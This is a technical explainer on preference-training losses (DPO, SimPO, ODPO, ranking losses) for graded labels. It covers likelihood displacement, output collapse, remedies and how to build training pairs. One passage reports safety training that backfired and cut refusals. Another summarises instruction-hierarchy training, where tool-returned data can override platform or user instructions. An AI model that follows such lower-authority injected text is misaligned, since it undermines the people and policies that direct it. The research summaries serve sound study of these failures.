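A higher score means more similar outputs. In all the models shown, the score perfectly ranked subsets of 512 pairs by the severity of displacement. For two single-token labels, the score is always zero because the model predicts both from the same hidden state, so the score can't be used to choose among such pairs.

### Why labels may be especially exposed

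None of these experiments used severity grades, but there are reasons to expect displacement with them. In outputs such as "Severity: 3" and "Severity: 2", the text before the digit has the same probability and cancels from DPO's loss, so the loss doesn't directly keep that probability from falling. The shared text also cancels from SimPO's loss if the outputs have the same length. If the chosen output is longer, SimPO's gradient lowers the shared text's probability. This could contribute to failures like the one in emotion grading, where a model trained with SimPO lost the required output format.

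Two nearly identical outputs probably produce similar hidden states after the digit, which means a high CHES score. But Razin and colleagues found that edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, didn't predict displacement. Displacement depends on how similar the outputs are inside the model, so this inference about label strings needs to be tested on the model in question.

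A fixed set of labels adds another source of conflict, because the same grade, such as 3, is chosen for some messages and rejected for others. Razin and colleagues prove that a chosen output's probability can fall when pairs from other prompts reject that output. The updates from these pairs work against each other until the model learns from the messages when each grade is right.

Some indirect evidence comes from mathematics, where changing one token can also make a right answer wrong. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 68.7% of a set of school mathematics problems before preference training, 49.8% after DPO and 50.7% after SimPO. With ORPO, a related method that includes an SFT loss, it solved 64.6%. The training data were general chat preferences, so displacement is only one possible explanation.

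Pairs of similar outputs have also made safety training backfire. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the training was meant only to teach refusal.

Longer training doesn't necessarily reverse a fall in the chosen output's probability. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries for four passes through the data (epochs). Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. Judged by GPT-4, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch but only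 34.7% after four. The result comes from one main model and dataset, but it is a good reason to check the chosen output's probability early in training.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen output. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, this prevented the fall in refusals. Cho and colleagues object that the added term can outweigh the DPO loss. With β = 0.1 and a weight of 1 on the added term, it pushes up the probability of the chosen output at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, and the ratio grows as DPO's own weight shrinks.

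For graded labels this is less of a drawback, since the aim is to raise the probability of the right label. But a model trained this way has learned mostly through SFT. If it beats a plain SFT model, one can credit the preference pairs only when both models have had the same amount of training.

Changing the data can work better than changing the loss. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusals rose more than when they added the SFT term to the loss. For grades, however, discarding pairs with similar responses could remove the comparisons between neighbouring grades, which are often the hardest to learn.

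Other remedies limit the effect of the rejected output. Mouiche and Bahi compared several on Pythia-410M. IPO trains towards a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, Cal-DPO ties the implicit rewards to fixed targets, and DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term for all pairs. Their own method, Gate-DPO, weakens the rejected term only when the rejected output is already unlikely. The table shows changes in log-probability.

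| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The two methods with the largest margins also damaged unrelated responses the most, so a large margin does not show that training is going well. Cal-DPO did nearly as well as Gate-DPO, and both raised the probability of the chosen responses.

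On single-token grades, Gate-DPO's effect would depend on the rejected grade's probability, not on its distance from the correct grade. With its default settings for whole outputs, the gate multiplies the rejected term by $\sigma(50(p-0.10))$, where $p$ is the rejected grade's probability. For model A, this factor is about 0.02 for grade 0 and almost 1 for grade 2. Training would largely stop lowering the probability of grade 0, the serious mistake, which is already unlikely, and would continue to lower the probability of grade 2, the near miss.

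Cho and colleagues replace the rejected output's probability in the loss with a mixture of its probabilities under the current model and the reference model. Pushing the current model's probability towards zero then lowers the loss only a little. For a single pair and a steadily falling loss, they prove that the chosen output keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability, where $\lambda$ is the current model's weight in the mixture. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the probability of a chosen grade that started at 0.50 could not fall below 0.25.

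Pipano and colleagues change the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Their loss, SquaredPO, in effect doubles β for an output whose probability has halved. Of the chosen summaries whose probability fell in the first epoch, only 4.21% then continued to lose probability, and the win rate was still 51.0% after four epochs. They derive a condition that is necessary for preventing displacement, but they do not prove that it is sufficient. One of their assumptions is that some output outside the pair is at least as good as both outputs in it. When the true grade is 3, this holds for "2 over 0" but not for "3 over 0" if only the five grades count as outputs, so their theoretical argument for displacement is weaker in the second case.

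*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue. For ambiguous pairs, it proposes trying small changes to the model during training and favouring those that make the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely.

### Changes inside the network

The same geometry suggests a simple account of what DPO does to a model. As Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, explain, the log-probability gap between two possible next tokens is a dot product:

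$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=\langle h(x),\,W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

The quickest way to widen the gap is to shift the hidden state along $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. Raina and colleagues (2025), whose analysis Jafari and colleagues restate, go further and approximate DPO as a shift in roughly the same direction for all inputs. The equation is exact for one pair of tokens, but the shared direction is only a local approximation and doesn't follow from the equation when examples compare different tokens.

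Shifting every hidden state in the same way could make a chat model more polite, because politeness is desirable in most answers, but it could not teach a model to grade messages. A shift from grade 0 towards grade 3 would improve the grading of threats and worsen the grading of harmless messages by the same amount. A grader needs shifts that depend on the message, so evidence that DPO changes a model's general style is weak evidence that it can teach a model to distinguish between grades.

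Li and colleagues cite a case study of toxicity by Lee and colleagues (2024) as evidence that DPO changes behaviour by shifting the residual stream, the running total of vectors that each layer adds to. Toxicity is also a general tendency, and reducing it requires a change in the same direction almost everywhere, so the study doesn't show how DPO learns to separate neighbouring grades.

### A shared shift that destroys text generation

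A ranking loss depends only on differences between scores, so lowering them all equally doesn't change it. In *ECHO*, Li and colleagues compared hidden states before and after training and found a harmful shift of this kind, which they call the common-mode offset. It was nearly the same across tokens, prompts, and chosen and rejected responses. In four models, the offset alone lowered the log-probability of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the margin between them by only 0.2 to 2.7.

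The offset also raises the logits of some tokens more than others. In the Llama 2 model trained on driving responses, 89% of the probability that other tokens lost went to "textt", a fragment the original model almost never used. Almost every sampled response then degenerated into repeating that fragment. Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed in a similar way, some onto a single token and others onto forms of one word, such as "crash".

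There is strong evidence that the offset causes the collapse. Adding the offset to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not. In the main experiment, computing the loss without the offset prevented the collapse. Adding cross-entropy on the chosen response did not prevent it, so this usual remedy for displacement may not work here.

DPO does not typically cause the collapse. Most of these runs used the per-token ranking loss, which for two responses is SimPO without its target margin. Standard DPO also produced the offset, but text generation stayed intact even after three times the usual training. SimPO caused a collapse when Li and colleagues trained all the weights of two base models for that long. In training that started from an SFT model and followed the official SimPO recipe, the offset grew without causing a collapse.

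Li and colleagues attribute DPO's safety to the small change it requires per token, not to the reference model. This advantage may not carry over to short labels. At β = 0.1, DPO's weight falls to 5% of its maximum once the margin has grown by about 29 in log-probability. Over a 200-token response, that is 0.15 per token, but with a single-token label the whole change must come from one token. With β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO's weight falls to 5% of its maximum at a margin of about 2 per token, when a single-token chosen label is about seven times as likely as the rejected one. DPO therefore pushes for a larger change than SimPO on single-token labels, although a short run with a low learning rate may stop long before this difference matters. Li and colleagues didn't test single-token labels.

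Models could have high ranking accuracy despite the damage. In 17 runs on general chat data, the models that ranked unseen responses best tended to produce the samples that two reward models scored lowest. In 2024, Chen and colleagues had seen a similar reversal once training moved a model far from its reference model.

Software that reads only the probabilities of the five grade tokens would not detect a collapse onto "textt", because it ignores all other tokens. Its grades could still be biased, because a shared offset adds a fixed amount to each grade's logit for every message, and that amount can differ between grades. If the offset favours grade 4, the model will grade systematically too high.

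## How pairs and rankings can carry degrees of difference

DPO and SimPO ignore the distance between two grades unless the training data or the loss encodes it. One way to encode it is to train on more pairs, with the grade closer to the truth as the winner. On a scale from 0 to 4, when the true grade is 3, nine of the ten possible pairs have a winner, and grades 2 and 4 tie. Four pairs match the true grade with a wrong one (3 over 2, 3 over 4, 3 over 1 and 3 over 0). The other five rank the wrong grades by their distance from the truth (2 over 1, 2 over 0, 4 over 1, 4 over 0 and 1 over 0). There are no ties when the true grade is 0 or 4, and two when it is 2.

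### What the extra pairs add

Suppose a model gives all five grades equal probability and takes one DPO step on a whole set of pairs. Every pair has the same weight at the start, so each grade's logit moves in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In the table, each net win adds half a unit to the logit.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pairs, wins minus losses | −1 | −1 | −1 | +4 | −1 |
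| Probability afterwards | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Nine pairs, wins minus losses | −4 | −2 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The four pairs leave all the errors tied, while the nine pairs put them in the right order. But the correct grade gets less probability with the nine pairs, because grades 2 and 4 are the preferred answer in most of their pairs.

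Pairs can represent any order in a row of the cost table. For example, if the correct grade is 3 and grading too low is penalised twice as heavily as grading too high, the tie between 2 and 4 becomes a tenth pair, 4 over 2. Without that doubling, penalties based on the distance from the correct grade produce the same nine pairs as penalties based on the squared distance, so the pairs can't show whether answering 0 is three or nine times as bad as answering 2.

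### Recovering a soft target with DPO

In principle, DPO can learn distances too. Take the soft target for grade 3 from earlier, (0.026, 0.070, 0.192, 0.521, 0.192), in which each extra grade of distance divides the probability by e, and a reference model with equal probabilities. At DPO's optimum, the log odds that one output beats another equal β times the change in their log-probability gap. Grade 3 must become e times as likely as grade 2 and e³ times as likely as grade 0, so it has to win these shares of its comparisons:

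| Pair | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 over 2 | 0.525 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 3 over 1 | 0.550 | 0.881 | 1 |
| 3 over 0 | 0.574 | 0.953 | 1 |

A hard label records the chosen output as always winning, which removes the difference between the rows. If each pair carried the correct share of wins instead, the four pairs that compare the true grade with a wrong one would determine the odds of grade 3 against every other grade, and the remaining odds could be calculated from those.

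If random votes supplied these shares, each pair would need about 800 votes at β = 0.1 before the difference between 0.525 and 0.574 was twice its standard error. At β = 1, the corresponding shares are further apart, and about 20 votes per pair would be enough. If the distances are already known, it is easier to put them directly into the loss with a soft target, which needs no pairs or reference model.

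With DPO, any numbers that encode distance between grades must allow for the reference model. Model B makes grade 3 about 17 times as likely as grade 2, while the soft target makes it only 2.7 times as likely. If model B is the reference and β is 1, DPO reaches the target only if grade 2 wins 86% of its comparisons with grade 3, even though the target makes grade 3 more likely. SimPO wouldn't need this correction if it used preference shares and no target margin.

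### Ways to attach a number to a pair

In the table below, $u$ is the chosen output's implicit reward minus the rejected output's. The last column gives the value of $u$ that minimises the loss for a single pair.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Best gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | $-\log\sigma(u)$ | none |
| Offset Δ | $-\log\sigma(u-\Delta)$ | none |
| Weight $m$ | $-m\log\sigma(u)$ | none |
| Soft preference label $p$ | $-p\log\sigma(u)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-u)$ | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
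| Squared error, size $w$ | $(u-w)^2$ | $w$ |
| Thresholds $a<b$, middle level | $-\log[\sigma(b-u)-\sigma(a-u)]$ | $(a+b)/2$ |
| Threshold $a$, strongest level | $-\log\sigma(u-a)$ | none |

"None" means that the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as described earlier for DPO on unanimous preferences.

Giving some pairs a larger weight makes the model train harder on serious mistakes. If the pair that prefers grade 3 to grade 0 has a weight of 3, and the pair that prefers grade 3 to grade 2 has a weight of 1, the first update is three times as strong for the first pair. When the model can't fit every example, the weights change which errors training reduces first. But they don't set how much more likely grade 2 should be than grade 0 once the model gets both pairs right.

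A soft preference label sets a finite gap, but the label must be chosen to suit β. Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example labels for four strengths of preference. At β = 1, a label of 0.65 trains the model to multiply the reference model's odds by 1.9. At β = 0.1, the same label sets a target factor of nearly 500, even though it describes the weakest of the four preferences. Spread over many tokens, that factor is a small change to each one, but it is a very large change for a single digit.

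This loss can also handle ties by giving them a label of 0.5. In DPO, however, a tie between grades 2 and 4 trains the model to keep the ratio between their probabilities the same as in the reference model, not to make the two grades equally likely. If model A is the reference, grade 2 stays 3.5 times as likely as grade 4.

### Offsets from scores

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, interpret the Bradley–Terry probability as the chance that the chosen output's reward is still ahead after random noise is added to both rewards. Their method, ODPO, maximises the chance that it is ahead by at least an offset:

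$$\Delta=\alpha\, f\big(\mathrm{score}(y_w)-\mathrm{score}(y_l)\big)$$

Here $f$ is any increasing function, and α = 0 gives plain DPO. For grades, the score can be the negative of the answer's penalty. If the steps between grades are equal and $f$ is linear, the pair "3 over 0" gets three times the offset of "3 over 2".

Training can push a pair's gap past the offset, because the update's weight, $\beta\,\sigma(\Delta-u)$, is still half its maximum when the gap $u$ equals the offset $\Delta$ and never falls to zero. If training stopped with every pair at the same loss, the gaps would differ by exactly the differences in offset, but the loss does not ensure that training stops there.

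Choosing the size of the offsets is also difficult. At β = 0.1, offsets of 0.1 and 0.3 correspond to the soft target above, but the first updates then have weights of 0.0525 and 0.0574, which differ by only 9%. Offsets of 1 and 3 separate the weights more, at 0.073 and 0.095, but an offset of 3 means multiplying the reference model's odds by about ten trillion. Offsets that work for long responses are therefore a poor guide for single-token labels.

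Amini and colleagues tested ODPO on tasks where a classifier could score the outputs. They trained GPT2-Large to write positive film reviews and compared runs by average reward and by distance from the original model. ODPO produced all of the runs that no other run beat on both measures at 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, and 66% of them at 7,500. For avoiding toxic text, it produced 100% of them at 8,000 and 9,000 pairs and 57% at 10,000. ODPO with offsets based on human ratings also did better than DPO on summaries. These percentages don't show how large ODPO's advantage was, and a model can learn to be generally more positive without distinguishing between grades.

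### Offsets from a hierarchy

Offsets can also come from relations between categories. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) does this for models that receive instructions from five sources. From highest to lowest authority, these are the platform's policy (level 0), the developer's system prompt, the settings for an individual user, the user's message, and data returned by tools (level 4). In each preference pair, the chosen response obeys the higher authority, level $i$, and the rejected response obeys the lower one, level $j$.

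They tried two rules for the offset. The linear rule, $0.3(j-i)$, depends only on how far apart the levels are. The bilateral rule, $0.3(j-i)(4-i)$, also grows with the authority of the source that the rejected response disobeys. A tool overriding the platform's policy gets an offset of 1.2 under the linear rule and 4.8 under the bilateral one. A tool overriding the user's message gets 0.3 under both. The bilateral rule resembles a cost table in which the penalty depends on the true label as well as the distance.

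Bolliger and Jäger trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,700 pairs and varied only the offsets. The middle column covers only conflicts between the platform's policy and tool data.

| Offsets | Conflicts resolved correctly | Widest conflicts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 81.4% | 90.0% | 12.0% |
| Linear | 71.9% | 75.0% | 2.4% |
| Bilateral | 83.8% | 97.5% | 5.7% |

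The bilateral rule did better than DPO on all three measures. Bolliger and Jäger say that it also improves on the linear rule in conflict resolution and refusals, but the linear rule actually produced fewer refusals. The linear rule did worse than no offset, even on the widest conflicts, where its offset was largest, and it is unclear why. The bilateral rule's gain of 2.4 percentage points over DPO is weak evidence because the experiment used one model and one training run per setting.

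They also say the offset guarantees a minimum gap "at the optimum". For a hard preference label, this is true only because the optimal gap is infinite, so the offset can't be used to predict the gap in a trained model.

### Learned thresholds on preference strength

Afsharrad and colleagues let the model learn how large a difference in reward corresponds to each strength of preference. They apply the ordered logit model described earlier to the difference between two responses' rewards. Thresholds divide this difference into seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better).

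A middle level has two thresholds, and its loss is lowest when the gap is halfway between them, so thresholds at 1 and 2 give a best gap of 1.5. The strongest level has only a lower threshold, so its loss is the same as the offset loss and again has no finite optimum. As with severity grades, the thresholds need a penalty on their size.

The experiments used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets of human preferences, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. On RewardBench, symmetric thresholds, which treat "better" and "worse" as mirror images, averaged 78.5% over the six combinations of model and dataset. Weights averaged 76.8%, offsets 75.4% and soft preference labels 73.8%. But thresholds came first in only three of the six combinations.

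Ranking accuracy doesn't show whether a model predicts the strength of a preference. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2. Some of the methods they compared don't predict levels of preference strength, so they froze those models after training and fitted thresholds to their rewards.

| Method and data | Mean absolute error | Exact level | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
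| Learned thresholds, 8,677 training pairs | 0.443 | 60.2% | 95.7% |
| Learned thresholds, 448 test pairs | 1.060 | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Soft labels, 448 test pairs | 1.725 | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Offsets, 448 test pairs | 2.181 | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Weights, 448 test pairs | 2.667 | 10.9% | 37.1% |

The test results are the better measure of how well the model predicts preference strength. Exact accuracy fell by half between the training and test data, so much of the model's apparent ability came from memorisation. The paper also reports about 55% exact accuracy and 85% within one level on unseen data, but those figures are for HelpSteer3's validation set.

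Learning the thresholds during training clearly did better, but the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage. The researchers fitted the other methods' thresholds on the models' training examples, where reward gaps tend to be larger than on new data. Fitting them on held-out pairs would have been fairer.

When the threshold model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the wrong response led by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. This difference overstates the improvement, because the penalty on thresholds also keeps rewards small, so the two models use different scales. The fall in the number of errors, from 433 to 282, doesn't depend on the scale.

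The same paper gives formulas for using thresholds in DPO but doesn't test them. Thresholds may add little when the pairs are made from known grades. Human ratings of preference strength are noisy, and the noise helps determine where the thresholds belong. If a rule assigns the strength of every pair, a flexible model can satisfy all the thresholds, and their final positions will depend mostly on the penalty.

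### Rankings of several outputs

A listwise loss uses the whole ranking at once. The best-known version comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. It picks the best output from the full list, then the best of the rest, and so on:

$$P(y_1\succ\dots\succ y_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j\ge k}e^{s_j}}$$

In DPO-style training, the score $s$ is the implicit reward. Suppose the scores of grades 3, 2, 1 and 0 are 0, −1, −2 and −3. The probability of choosing the highest grade is then 0.64 from all four, 0.67 from the remaining three and 0.73 from the last two, which gives the full ranking a probability of 0.31. Moving the scores further apart raises the ranking's probability towards 1, so a fixed ranking does not determine a finite gap between scores.

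The loss also ignores how much better one output is than the next. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out in *LiPO* that it treats quality scores of (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49) identically. The table separates losses that use only the order of the outputs from those that also use their scores.

| Loss | Information used | Finite best gaps? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | order | no |
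| Plackett–Luce | order | no |
| Mallows-RMJ | order | no |
| LiPO-λ | values, as weights | no |
| Smoothed NDCG | values, as gains | no |
| Listwise softmax | values, as targets | yes, if all values are above zero |

LiPO-λ and the NDCG methods borrow a measure from search engines. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) multiplies each item's gain by a discount that shrinks down the list, then adds up the results. Dividing by the highest possible total gives NDCG. With a label value of $\psi$ and a position of $\tau$, the usual formula is

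$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_i\frac{2^{\psi_i}-1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)}$$

Suppose the correct grade has a value of 1 and each step away from it subtracts one third. If the model ranks the grades 3, 2, 4, 1, 0, swapping 3 with 2 lowers DCG by 0.15, and swapping 3 with 0 lowers it by 0.61. LiPO-λ weights each pair in DPO's loss by this change, so "3 over 0" gets four times the weight of "3 over 2". The pair "1 over 0" gets a weight of only 0.01 because both grades are near the bottom of the list.

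*Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) trains models on NDCG. It replaces sorting with a smooth approximation, because a sorted order changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. With log-probabilities as scores, example model A has an NDCG of 1.00 and model B has 0.91. But a model with nearly equal probabilities in the right order also gets 1.00, so NDCG can't replace a measure of calibration.

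The listwise softmax loss takes each label value's share of the total as the target probability:

$$-\sum_k\frac{\psi_k}{\sum_j\psi_j}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If the scores are the logits of the five grade tokens, this loss is cross-entropy with a soft target. A preference loss that makes full use of the label values can therefore be the same as the supervised loss.

### What the ranking experiments found

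Liu, Qin and colleagues compared these losses on chat data. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from a T5 model with 770 million parameters, and a larger model assigned the label values. The table shows how often PaLM 2 preferred the trained model's output to the reference text.

| Loss | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett–Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% |
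| Listwise softmax | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% |

LiPO-λ's gain over DPO was about one point on summaries, roughly the size of the uncertainty in each figure, and three points on dialogue. Human raters showed a clearer preference, choosing LiPO-λ's summary as the best of three 40% of the time, compared with 19% for DPO and 16% for Plackett–Luce.

The softmax loss did badly, but this is weak evidence against soft targets for grades, which can be much sharper than the targets this loss was trained on. Each response's label value was its average chance of beating the eight responses in its list, counting itself as an even match. Under that rule, even a response certain to beat all the others would get a target probability of only 23%.

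Another test used human rankings with no separate quality scores. LiPO-λ reached 27.1%, DPO 25.5% and Plackett–Luce 23.5%. With only 155 validation prompts, LiPO-λ's lead over DPO amounts to two or three prompts. The label values came from the ranks, so the result is little evidence of whether knowing the real differences in quality helps.

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, compared two models of feedback in which someone picks the best few responses from a set. Multinomial logit is the Plackett–Luce model, cut off after the first few choices. Mallows-RMJ uses only positions in a ranking. With two outputs, the better one therefore has the same chance of winning however large the difference, so "3 over 2" is as certain as "3 over 0".

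The results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The columns show win rates on Arena-Hard and win rates against the preferred responses in the UltraFeedback test set. The training prompts also came from UltraFeedback.

| Training | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 32.6% | 62.4% |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two of five | 29.6% | 52.0% |
| Multinomial logit, top two of five | 35.8% | 64.0% |
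| Mallows-RMJ, one pair | 36.5% | 66.3% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two of five | 37.2% | 68.9% |

Most of the improvement on Arena-Hard came from changing the loss, since Mallows-RMJ with one pair already beat multinomial logit with the top two. With five responses, ranking the top three or four instead of the top two changed the Arena-Hard score by at most half a point and lowered the AlpacaEval 2 scores. Tang and Feng suspect this is because the order of the weaker responses is noisier.

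DPO got worse when it trained on more pairs, although Liu, Qin and colleagues had found that it can benefit from longer lists. The extra pairs may have hurt because the second-best of five responses wins three of its four pairs, so training raises its probability along with that of the best response, as happened to grade 2 in the example with nine pairs. Zhao and colleagues found that using all pairs was not significantly better than only pairing the best response with each of the others. For grades, these results are a reason to check that the extra pairs don't take too much probability from the correct label.

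The success of Mallows-RMJ suggests that order alone can be enough for chat, where quality scores are themselves uncertain. A penalty table for grades doesn't have that noise, so discarding its distances would help less. The gradient of Tang and Feng's smoothed loss is largest when two scores are close and fades when they are far apart, even if their order is wrong, which is a weakness similar to that of earth mover's distance.

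### Whether comparisons are enough

The methods above are based on the assumption that numbers improve on plain comparisons. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that numbers are sometimes necessary, and proves that no algorithm using only the direction of each preference can always find the best available model.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose one model grades a death threat 0 instead of 4 but grades a joke correctly, while another grades the threat correctly but gives the joke 1 instead of 0. A developer who cares most about threats and one who cares most about jokes would label the pairs identically, preferring 4 over 0 for the threat and 0 over 1 for the joke. An algorithm given only these labels must choose the same model for both developers, so its choice is wrong for one of them. If it also has a table that assigns a penalty of 4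 to the first mistake and 1 to the second, it can choose the second model.

The theorem assumes that the developer's preferences over models are consistent and add up across prompts, and that the labels record only which output is better. It also assumes a real trade-off, because if one available model is best on every prompt, comparisons can be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that trade-offs occur in practice. During a DPO run, 27% of the 100 validation examples they followed had a higher loss than at the start.

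The paper includes ODPO among the methods the theorem rules out. This is correct if ODPO's offsets come from a reward model trained only on comparisons. The theorem doesn't apply to offsets from a cost table or human quality ratings, which contain information that the theorem's labels lack.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that repeated comparisons don't reliably measure how much better one output is than another. People do disagree more often when two outputs are close, but agreement isn't the same as importance. Nearly everyone would prefer a text without a spelling mistake to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, but the second improvement matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison per pair, which can't show how often people would disagree.

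One method asks annotators how much they would pay for the better response. Five annotators did this for over 25,000 pairs and reported that it took 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. The DPO version uses a squared error to train the gap in implicit reward towards the stated amount, so every pair has a finite target. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, setting the amount to β times the difference in distance would recover the soft target exactly.

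In a small test where annotators could judge whole models, the method put more weight on the one they preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. With preferences simulated by a reward model, it achieved a 50% higher average reward. Results were weaker after training on the real payment data: the model picked the preferred response in 51.6% of unseen pairs, compared with 51.1% for DPO, both close to guessing. With the pairs weighted by the stated amounts, the gap was wider, at 56.7% compared with 52.8%.

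These experiments change both the loss and the data, so it is hard to isolate the benefit of the amounts. IPO, which trains every pair towards the same fixed margin, would have been a useful control. The amounts were also hypothetical, since nobody had to pay.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) makes a more modest case for graded labels. It uses soft preference labels and suggests telling annotators what each answer means, for example that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. Its main assumption is that, for each pair, the labels average out to the true share of people who prefer the response. If that share is 80% and annotators can answer only "better", "same" or "worse", the assumption holds when 60% say "better" and 40% say "same".

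Under this assumption, binary and graded labels have the same expected loss for any given model, so neither has an advantage with unlimited data. With limited data, graded labels help because they vary less around the true share, which leaves less noise for a model to fit. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise, and extend the proof to DPO.

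The experiments used labels simulated from a 27-billion-parameter reward model, so the assumption was true by design. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, which differed from the training data.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact shares | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle level. On data like the training set, the two-level and exact labels differed by at most half a point.

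Liu, Pan and colleagues think a graded label should measure how many people prefer an output, while Whitfill and Slocum think it should measure how much the difference between outputs matters. Labels based on agreement don't show how harmful a mistake is, and neither do soft targets made from annotators' answers. If every annotator agrees that a message is a death threat, "4 over 3" and "4 over 0" both get a label of 1.

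## Making preference pairs from labelled data

A labelled dataset already gives the correct output for each input, so making preference pairs mostly means choosing an incorrect output to pair with it. That choice determines which mistakes training corrects.

### From labels to pairs

The first step is to train an SFT model on the labels. DPO uses this model as its reference, and the model's errors show what it still has to learn. In speech recognition, *From Oracle to Noisy Context* (2026) applies DPO after SFT, using selected utterances with the correct transcript as the chosen output and the model's own transcript as the rejected one.

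The next step is to count the SFT model's errors on held-out data, since the model may have memorised its training labels. A confusion table records how often the model gave each wrong grade for each true grade. The held-out messages now influence training, so the final test needs different ones.

Once each message has a rejected grade, doubtful pairs are worth removing. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a prompt that asks for a topic number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. Both responses begin with the correct number, but the chosen one goes on to a long series of unrelated problems, while the rejected one adds only a short explanation. RE-PO gives such pairs little weight.

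When the labels are grades, doubt about the correct label usually comes from disagreement between annotators. If six annotators chose grade 3 and four chose grade 2, the preference for 3 over 2 is weak. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that DPO datasets typically contain only clear preferences. But a soft preference label, 0.6 in this example, would keep weak preferences between neighbouring grades in the training data.

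Longer outputs need further checks. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) excludes pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model doesn't learn to prefer responses for their length. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a judge model, used another model to write arguments for both the correct and the incorrect judgement. The argument didn't match the judgement in 23.7% of rejected outputs and 0.8% of chosen ones. A filter removed the mismatched chosen outputs.

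The last decision is how many pairs to make per input. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared one, two and three rejected outputs per input on two tasks that involve extracting labelled records from text. On the first task, using three rejected outputs instead of one raised average F1 by 3.1 points. On the second, it raised F1 by only 0.6 points, and two did just as well. In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which used images, performance peaked at three. It is reasonable to start with one pair per message and then test two or three.

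### Choosing the rejected grade

Suppose the SFT model misgraded 80 held-out messages of grade 3, marking 2 as grade 0, 6 as grade 1, 60 as grade 2 and 12 as grade 4. The table compares four ways of choosing the rejected grade. In each case, training raises model A's logit for grade 3 by one unit and lowers the logits of the rejected grades by a total of one unit, split in proportion to each grade's share of the pairs.

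| Rejected grade | Share of pairs rejecting 0, 1, 2, 4 | Probability of 0 or 1 | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 5.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Random | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 77.7% |
| At least two grades away | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 1.6% | 19.0% | 73.9% |
| From the confusion table | 2.5%, 7.5%, 75%, 15% | 2.9% | 10.0% | 82.0% |
| Experts' list: 2 and 3 are hard to separate | 0%, 0%, 100%, 0% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 83.0% |

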